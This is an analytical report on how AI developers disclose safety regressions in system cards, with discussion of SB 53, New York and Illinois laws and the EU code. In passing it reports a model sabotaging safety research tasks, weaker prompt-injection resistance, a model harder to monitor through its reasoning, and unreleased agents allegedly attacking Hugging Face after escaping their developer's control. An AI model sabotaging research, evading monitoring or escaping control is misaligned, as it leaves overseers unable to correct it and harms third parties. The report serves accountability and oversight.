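In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" on requests related to its usage policy. Two sentences later, it acknowledged regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm and added that new standing instructions on claude.ai had largely dealt with them.

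Anthropic was more direct about the next models in that line, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the card's summary, it called the results "mixed" and wrote that the model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". In the body of the card, it reported that when a user made a harmful request in a single message and the model had no system prompt, 94.67% of Mythos 5.1's answers were harmless, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5.

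Three weeks later, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5 as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5 on the same kind of test. It noted that the new model gave a slightly lower share of harmless answers to single messages and did worse on surveillance and influence operations in longer conversations, but it gave no figures for these changes in the summary. For both September releases, questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of the drop from Opus 5 on single messages.

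OpenAI's 2026 reports also contain declines. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, points to a test where GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and complains that OpenAI does not describe exactly what it is measuring. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast a small rise in forbidden sexual content. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor by reading its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. The two results are best read together, because a company may miss more violations by a model that is harder to monitor.

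The developers' adjectives do not follow any common scale:

| Model | What got worse | Developer's description | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Violations in the multilingual test | Slight | 5.4 points |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Answers to single harmful requests | Undesirable "somewhat more often" | 2.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answers to single harmful requests | Harmless rate "slightly lower" | No figure in the summary |
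| GPT-5.6 Sol | Forbidden sexual content in ordinary use | Notable | 0.02 points |

OpenAI used the strongest description for the smallest change in the table. It had a reason, because 0.02 points was a large relative rise in a test on ordinary conversations. Google and Anthropic used sets of test prompts, and a change of several points on those may mean little or a great deal for ordinary users. Readers therefore need the two rates and a description of the prompts, not just a word like "slight" or "notable".

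When a company reports a worse result, such as a rise in violations, readers also need to know how much worse it would have had to be to change the company's decision. In an exercise on dangerous capabilities, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, but asked what higher number would have changed it.

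### Simula's criticism of Anthropic

Researchers led by Michael Riegler at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how open the documents were and whether outsiders could verify the results, but did not test the models.

Simula's researchers found three safety regressions in the Mythos 5 card. The UK's AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injections, and the model handled the risk of self-harm less well. The researchers acknowledge that Anthropic reported all three, but write that it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model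 as better than the evidence showed.

The criticism is only partly fair for self-harm. The reassuring sentence comes first, and a hurried reader might stop there, but Anthropic reported the regression in the same paragraph of the summary. The bigger problem is that "similarly" and "some regressions" are both vague, so the reader cannot tell which to give more weight.

Simula also finds similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concludes that the whole industry has this problem. The fall from 99.8% to 96.3% supports the claim that GPT-5.5 got worse on at least one test, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI presented the result misleadingly.

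The researchers credit Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (the presence of test material in a model's training data). But they criticise it for no longer disclosing certain details about contamination. They also criticise a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly notifying users. A customer who gets a poor answer on such a task may not know whether the model or the safeguard was responsible.

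Simula's method is good at finding a mismatch between a summary and the results that follow, and other readers could use it on any long card. It cannot reveal a bad result that a company left out of the card.

### Which earlier model to use

The most useful baseline is usually the model that customers will be moving from. For Mythos 5.1, this is Mythos 5, which Anthropic uses for its overall assessment. But when Anthropic explains the decline on single messages, it compares the model with Opus 5, its most recent release at the time, and rounds the gap up from 1.67 percentage points to almost two. It does not separately explain the gap with Mythos 5, which is 2.42 points.

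The table below gives the share of answers that the grader judged harmful. Without a system prompt, the new model's rate was 5.33%. On claude.ai, with Anthropic's standing instructions, it was 0.47%.

| Earlier model | Its rate without a system prompt | Change with the new model | Its rate on claude.ai | Change with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | +1.67 points | 1.46% | −0.99 points |
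| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | +2.00 points | 0.80% | −0.33 points |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | +2.27 points | 0.46% | +0.01 points |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | +2.42 points | Not available there | |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all these rates, because readers can then choose the baseline that matters to them. A writer with room for only one baseline should choose it before seeing the results.

The baseline's name may not be enough to identify it, because OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with the latest versions of its earlier models. The comparison is stricter than one with the launch version if the older model has improved since then, but if it has deteriorated, the new model will look better than it should. OpenAI's safety site lists an addendum for a 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna, so anyone who uses Luna as a baseline should give the version's date.

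Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. Anthropic called Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to Opus 5, and had earlier written that Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8. If four models in a row each score one point worse than the one before, and the company calls each comparable to its predecessor, results worsen by four points without any report mentioning a decline. A company could reveal such a decline by including the same older model in every comparison for a year or two.

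### Points, ratios and combined scores

Developers can report the same result as the share of good answers or the share of bad ones. A fall in harmless answers from 97.09% to 94.67% looks small, but it means that harmful answers nearly doubled, from 2.91% to 5.33%. The share of bad answers is the better choice for a safety report because people want to know about the bad answers.

Ratios can exaggerate a change when the starting rate is tiny. On the test that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-5.5's score fell by 3.5 points, but its failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about 18-fold. Because of rounding, the earlier score of 99.8% could be anything from 99.75% to 99.85%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 15 to 25. Mowshowitz also considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 failed only about 28% more often than that model. A writer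 should give both failure rates and the difference in points, and add a ratio only when the older model failed often enough for the ratio to be stable.

A net accuracy score can hide a decline, just as an overall safety score can. When Anthropic tested its models on factual questions without letting them look anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Its net score was only slightly lower. The additional wrong answers matter more than the net score to someone who relies on the model for medical facts, so the company should report the number of wrong answers next to the net score.

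### Tests that changed

A new model may score lower than its predecessor's published result only because the company has switched to a stricter test. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. In the new test, a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, often through ordinary tasks such as editing text or debugging code. Partial help now counts as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing.

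The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model behaved well in 90% of the 160 conversations and the conversations were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.6 percentage points. But conversations from the same scenario probably resemble one another, and if all ten in each scenario had the same outcome, the margin would be about 15 points. Anyone reporting a regression on this test should therefore give the number of scenarios as well as the number of conversations.

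Anthropic handled another change well. In one of its tests, an automated attacker tries up to 400 times to get a model with its safeguards on to help with a cyberattack. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, upgraded the model that checks for cheating and standardised on eight runs per model. It listed these changes and ran the new version of the test on all four models in the comparison. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Readers can therefore compare the four results with one another and know why the results may differ from those in earlier cards.

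Anthropic updated its surveillance test for Claude Sonnet 5. When a later system card reports a worse surveillance result, the writer should state whether both models were given the updated test.

### The model alone or with its safeguards

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 had almost the same rate of harmful answers as Fable 5 and a much lower rate than Opus 5. Without a system prompt, it did worse than both other models. Anthropic reports both results, so businesses that use the model through the API can see a decline that hardly affects claude.ai users.

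Comparing the two conditions also shows that Fable 5.1 depends more on its instructions than the earlier models did. The instructions reduced its harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about 11, compared with about seven for Fable 5 and 2.5 for Opus 5. Anthropic could have warned explicitly that a business switching from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 without writing good safety instructions of its own might see more harmful answers, even though claude.ai users see fewer.

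Both sets of results leave out other protections that Anthropic uses in its products, such as monitoring the model's internal activity during a conversation. Anthropic says these protections helped mitigate the declines in long conversations, but gives no figure for the improvement next to that claim. When a company uses a safeguard to argue that a regression matters less, it should publish the violation rate with the safeguard on.

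### What belongs in the summary

Anthropic writes in the summary of the Fable 5.1 card that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in long conversations, "with some differences, which we discuss below". On page 63, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Simula's complaint about reassuring headlines fits this case better than it fits the self-harm result. The declines may have been small, but a decline on biological weapons is important enough to name in the summary, even if only to say that it was small.

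Many people will read only the launch announcement. A paragraph on safety near the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated audit of conduct, and better resistance to prompt injection than Opus 5. It says that the broader alignment testing "still has limits" and links to the system card, but it does not mention the slightly lower rate of harmless answers or the declines on surveillance and influence operations. The paragraph is accurate, but a customer could reasonably conclude from it that Opus 5.5 is safer than Opus 5 in every respect, even though the audit measures something different from the tests of harmful requests.

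A good summary matters more when a report is long. In Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, the executive summary starts on page 5 and the alignment assessment on page 90. Few customers will read the pages in between to find out whether anything got worse. Writers could put a short table at the front that lists every regression, its size and the page with the details. In the summary, they should discuss the declines that could cause the most harm.

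### "Within the margin of error"

Anthropic writes in its Opus 5.5 summary that the model's results on elections were slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error". The summary does not give the margin. If a test has 300 separate harmful requests per model and violations rise from three to seven, they have more than doubled, but the rise of 1.3 points is still within the margin of error of about two points. It would be more informative to write, "We found no clear change, but the test could have missed a rise of up to three points."

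In the same sentence, Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed on political prompts, but doesn't say whether that improvement was also within the margin of error. Readers may then dismiss the decline and believe the improvement, even if the evidence for both is equally weak. In the Fable 5.1 card, by contrast, Anthropic said that a slight improvement in how its cyber safeguards treat legitimate work was probably noise.

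Writers also need to calculate the margin of error for the difference between the models' scores, because checking only whether the two scores' ranges overlap can miss a statistically significant change. If two independent scores each have a 95% margin of one point, the margin for their difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. A gap of 1.7 points is then statistically significant even though the ranges overlap.

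### Explaining the decline

An explanation for a regression has to account for the difference between the new model and the earlier ones. Anthropic says it deliberately grades single messages conservatively. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but still contained practical details. In one, the model refused to name a dose for an injection and then described how to make injecting safer. This helps readers interpret the 5.33%, but Anthropic graded the earlier models conservatively too, so strict grading alone cannot explain why the new model did worse.

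Readers would need a count of these milder answers for both models, as with Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the milder answers accounted for nearly all the increase, most readers would worry much less, and some public-health workers might prefer the new model's behaviour.

Companies can also explain away a result by criticising the test. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those criticisms are fair, but they applied before the model took the test. A company that knows a test has these faults should replace it or decide in advance what it will conclude from a high score.

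### A complete entry for one result

The table below restates the single-message result for Mythos 5.1 as a complete entry, with Mythos 5 as the baseline. It marks the details that Anthropic did not provide alongside the result.

| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.33% for Mythos 5.1, 2.91% for Mythos 5 | Calculated from Anthropic's harmless rates |
| Change | Up 2.42 points, or 83% | Calculated |
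| 95% interval for the change | About 1.7 to 3.2 points | Calculated, assuming that Anthropic's margins are 95% margins |
| Prompts | Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Anthropic |
| Number of prompts | | **Not supplied** |
| Settings for Mythos 5.1 | Final version, thinking on, no system prompt, no production safeguards | Anthropic |
| Rate on claude.ai | 0.47% for Fable 5.1, 0.46% for Fable 5 | Calculated from Anthropic's harmless rates |
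| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% for Mythos 5.1, 0.03% for Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| Main source of the decline | Illegal drugs, with less from disordered eating and targeted violence | Anthropic, for the gap with Opus 5 only |
| Rates for illegal drugs | | **Not supplied** |
| Number of violations at each level of severity | | **Not supplied** |
| False alarms for each model | | **Not supplied** |
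| Largest rise the company would accept | | **Not supplied** |
| Planned fix | | **Not supplied** |

Anthropic gives a margin of 0.73 points for Mythos 5.1 and 0.20 for Mythos 5, but does not explain next to the table what kind of margin these are. If they are standard errors, the interval for the difference between the two models widens to between 0.9 and 3.9 points, which still excludes zero. The new model's margin is also more than three times as wide as any older model's, perhaps because Anthropic graded far fewer of its answers. The number of prompts would help readers judge this.

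Most of the missing items would take a line each, and Anthropic probably has several of them already. The full entry belongs in the body of the card. In the summary, a few sentences would be enough:

> Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests, up from 2.9% for Claude Mythos 5. On claude.ai, the rate stayed at 0.5%. In long conversations without a system prompt, the model also did worse on biological weapons, surveillance and violent extremism. Businesses that build on the model should write their own safety instructions and test them, especially on questions about drugs.

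## Which releases need a report, and by when

Customers need a safety report most on the day a model becomes available, when they are deciding whether to switch to it. In 2025 and 2026, several large developers released models without a report or before it was ready, usually arguing that the type of release didn't require one. California has since set a legal deadline, but only for some models and a narrow set of risks.

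### Late and missing reports

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | Weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | None of its own |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None of its own |

Google defended the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro partly by calling the model a preview. It published a six-page card after three weeks and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. According to Kahn and Nolan, it also rejected as "inaccurate" any suggestion that it had broken its commitments. But anyone could use the preview through Google's AI Studio, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. A preview label means that the model may change, but it doesn't make a harmful answer less harmful, so it justifies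 a late report only if the company also limits who can use the model.

Google's 2023 promise at the White House covered major public models more powerful than the best then available. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*), so it could hardly argue that the promise didn't cover that model. At the Seoul summit, Google had also promised to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in its testing. It did not answer Fortune's question about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments (TIME, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*).

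OpenAI said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier, since OpenAI's own reasoning models scored higher on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the level that would block a release. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The argument is even weaker for ordinary content safety, because a mid-range model can have millions of users.

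### Pro versions

OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models for difficult tasks, at a much higher price. Its March 2026 system card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out the same day. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that matter to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They had discovered the problem when they accidentally spent $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro, instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, on a biology benchmark. Pro scored surprisingly well, and they could find no published safety results to check this against.

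A reader replied that a Pro version probably has the same weights as the Thinking model, with software around it that makes it reason through a problem several times and picks the best attempt. On this view, OpenAI's tests of the underlying model should already show that it is safe when someone builds such software around it. Mahajan and the co-author added a correction accepting that Pro was probably not a separate model, and noted that the practice went back at least to o3-pro.

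The reply works better for some tests than for others. If a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, software that makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a success will complete the task 89% of the time. A test that allows only one attempt would badly underestimate this. OpenAI had recognised the problem with GPT-5 and ran its biology tests on the Pro version too, because the model was close to the High threshold and extra computation could raise its scores.

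By March 2026, OpenAI was already applying its safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a better score from Pro would have changed what the framework required only if Pro had come near the Critical threshold. OpenAI could have addressed this with a few lines in the existing card, stating that the card covered Pro and reporting how much the extra computation raised the dangerous-capability scores.

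### Models used only inside the company

A company doesn't normally publish a system card for a model it hasn't released, even if it is running hundreds of copies internally. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

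Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary of what their internal models do, how long they work without human direction and which safeguards apply. Companies would also report scores on AI research benchmarks after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Outsiders could then notice a sudden jump in capability before a public launch. Charnock and colleagues also want the reports to include tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, so outsiders could notice a regression in safety before launch too.

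### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer of such a model must publish a basic report. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have further duties, and only these large developers can be fined for breaking the law's reporting rules.

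| What a large developer must provide | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| A transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | By the time it deploys the model | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
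| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions, and the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

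For models above the compute threshold, the deadline settles whether a preview needs a report. A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for use by someone outside the company, whatever it calls the release. Access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model is an exception. A small trial with hired testers would qualify for the exception, but a preview that students use for their homework almost certainly would not. A limited preview for paying customers is harder to classify, because the company may want both feedback and revenue.

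It is less clear whether Pro versions need a report. The law requires one for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but each large developer decides which modifications are substantial and must explain in its framework how it does so. A company could reasonably decide that running the same weights for longer is not a modification. The extra computation that makes a Pro version more capable also doesn't count towards the compute threshold, which covers only training.

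For internal models, companies submit their summaries through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public-records law, so a journalist can't request them. Charnock and colleagues add that the law doesn't specify which details about internal use a company should disclose.

The incident rules may also miss events that most people would consider serious. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack that injures nobody could still count if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might therefore have fallen outside the definition. In August, OpenAI asked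 California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, and bad publicity or a delayed launch could easily cost more.

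The compute threshold may be a bigger weakness than the fine. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, SB 53 did not require transparency reports for those models, and Anthropic published their system cards voluntarily. A commenter on that post thinks the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

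Training methods are becoming more efficient, so a fixed computing-power threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definition by 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. A threshold based on test scores would catch efficient models, but a company might not know whether the law applied until it had finished training. The legislature asked the department to consider this problem and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. They can't now unless the developer publishes how much computing power it used.

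### New York, Illinois and the threat of federal override

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes both as inspired by California's SB 53. That law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives the government some power to check it. The report argues that this approach suits a technology lawmakers know little about, because they can use the evidence to write better rules later.

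Under the RAISE Act, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York has already opened registration for these developers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A company that operates in both New York and California should plan to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for incidents, because it will rarely be able to use the 15 days California allows.

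The Illinois law also covers large frontier developers. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common elements of all three laws. It recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules.

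The federal government could still override these laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, which alarmed officials, especially in California, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

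Congress could override state laws directly, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had not passed an override by early December 2026, so companies should prepare to comply with the state laws.

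### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it is likely to cover many models that SB 53 does not. Companies must comply with the act, and they can show that they do by following the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

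A company that has signed the safety part must prepare a model report before it puts a covered model on the European market. It must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report describes the model, the company's assessment of its systemic risks and the measures taken against them. Charnock and colleagues quote a requirement to explain how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing and evaluating other models, so the report also covers internal use.

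The AI Office receives the fuller version, but the public may see much less. The code asks companies to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks its duties under the act up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

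### Would Google have had to publish the Gemini 2.5 Flash regression?

None of these laws has a general requirement for companies to publish the result when a new model does worse than an earlier one on an ordinary content-safety test. The April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a text violation rate 4.1 percentage points higher than that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. SB 53 would not have required Google to publish that figure even if it had been in force then.

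Google has not published how much computing power it used to train Flash, so it is unclear whether the law would have covered the model. If it had, Google would have had to publish a transparency report by the day the April preview opened to the public, with the basic facts about the model and a summary of Google's catastrophic-risk assessments. For Flash, Google had relied on its assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

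The violation rate would not have been part of that summary, because hateful dialogue in a historical novel falls far short of what SB 53 calls a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

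SB 53's rules against false statements would not have helped either. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. If Google had advertised Flash as safer than its predecessor in every respect, the claim would have been false, but the part about ordinary content would not have concerned catastrophic risk. The law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

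General consumer-protection law might apply to such an advertisement. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards, and the complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition law. But a law against misleading advertising mainly punishes companies for what they have said, so it is much harder to accuse a company that says nothing about its content-safety results.

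SB 53 could apply to a different regression. Claude Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than its predecessor on a test of long conversations about biological weapons. If Anthropic used that test in an assessment under its framework, and the law covered the model, Anthropic would have to summarise the assessment and its results. But the law does not require a comparison with the previous model, so a company could report that a model remained below its danger threshold without disclosing that the previous model was safer.

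European law comes a little closer. Besides weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the code asks companies to consider other possible systemic risks, such as hateful or violent content and child sexual abuse material. A company that identified one of these as a systemic risk of its model would have to analyse it in the report to the AI Office. The AI Act also requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, which the AI Office can request. Google could therefore have had to show the Flash results to European officials but not to its customers.

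The published table for Gemini 2.5 Flash contains more information than any of these laws would require. Lawmakers could require companies to report both models' violation rates on the same content-safety prompts, and the number of prompts, without specifying which prompts to use.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating this requirement.

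OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework, a High rating also called for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

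OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the system card was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it.

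OpenAI's factual claim is also open to doubt. It admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI was willing to treat the model as High in cybersecurity without proof, it is hard to see why it needed stronger evidence to take the same precaution for autonomy.

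The ambiguity could help OpenAI defend what it wrote in the system card, because SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI's reading amounted to a material change in the framework, the company also had to publish the revised version and a justification within 30 days.

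The law gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague framework contains fewer promises to break. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies are writing the standards by which they are judged. A company that wants to avoid this kind of dispute should clear up any doubt about its framework before the release, while it can still add any missing safeguard.

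The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December. The dispute continued in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models in large-scale internal use.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had published a second framework in May to meet its legal obligations, which said it would give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas, including loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI replied that its older Preparedness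 Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that it was confident it had complied with the law. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control.

This accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the tiers in the cards. If OpenAI never assigned them, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the cards, it seems to have omitted results that SB 53 requires in a transparency report. OpenAI's best defence may be that its assessments under the older framework covered the same risks, but that is hard to argue for loss of control.

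The Attorney General's November lawsuit is about the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents rather than missing tiers. Its title page cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But it too alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. The court may therefore have to decide how strictly to hold an AI company to its safety promises.

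## Checking a company's report from outside

Customers often have to judge a safety report within days, so they can't wait for court cases over safety promises, which can take years. Anyone can read the report critically, and outsiders with a paid account can repeat some of the tests, but examining unpublished evidence requires the company's permission.

### Reading the report against a standard

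In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how companies report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, covering the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, how they compare with a human or other baseline, and how the company interprets them. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated ones, so only 22 or 23 apply to a typical test.

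Companies usually publish less than several of the criteria require. A company should state what result would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. If OpenAI had reported on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in this way, it would have listed the expert testers' unease as a disagreement.

The table below applies seven of the criteria to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The last three rows apply them to a content-policy test, which is outside STREAM's scope, but McCaslin and colleagues note that many of the same considerations apply in other areas.

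| Criterion | Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result that would rule a danger in or out | Acquiring a virus | Partly met | A score of 0.80 counts as notable but doesn't settle the question |
| Safeguards active during the test | Part of the biology testing | Met | Anthropic used an earlier version without training to refuse harmful requests |
| Human scores | Virology questions with images | Met | Experts averaged 0.22 |
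| Overall conclusion tied to evidence | Biology tests together | Met | Anthropic uses the scores and expert exercises to judge which threshold the model has reached |
| Number of test items | Single harmful requests | Not met | No number next to the result |
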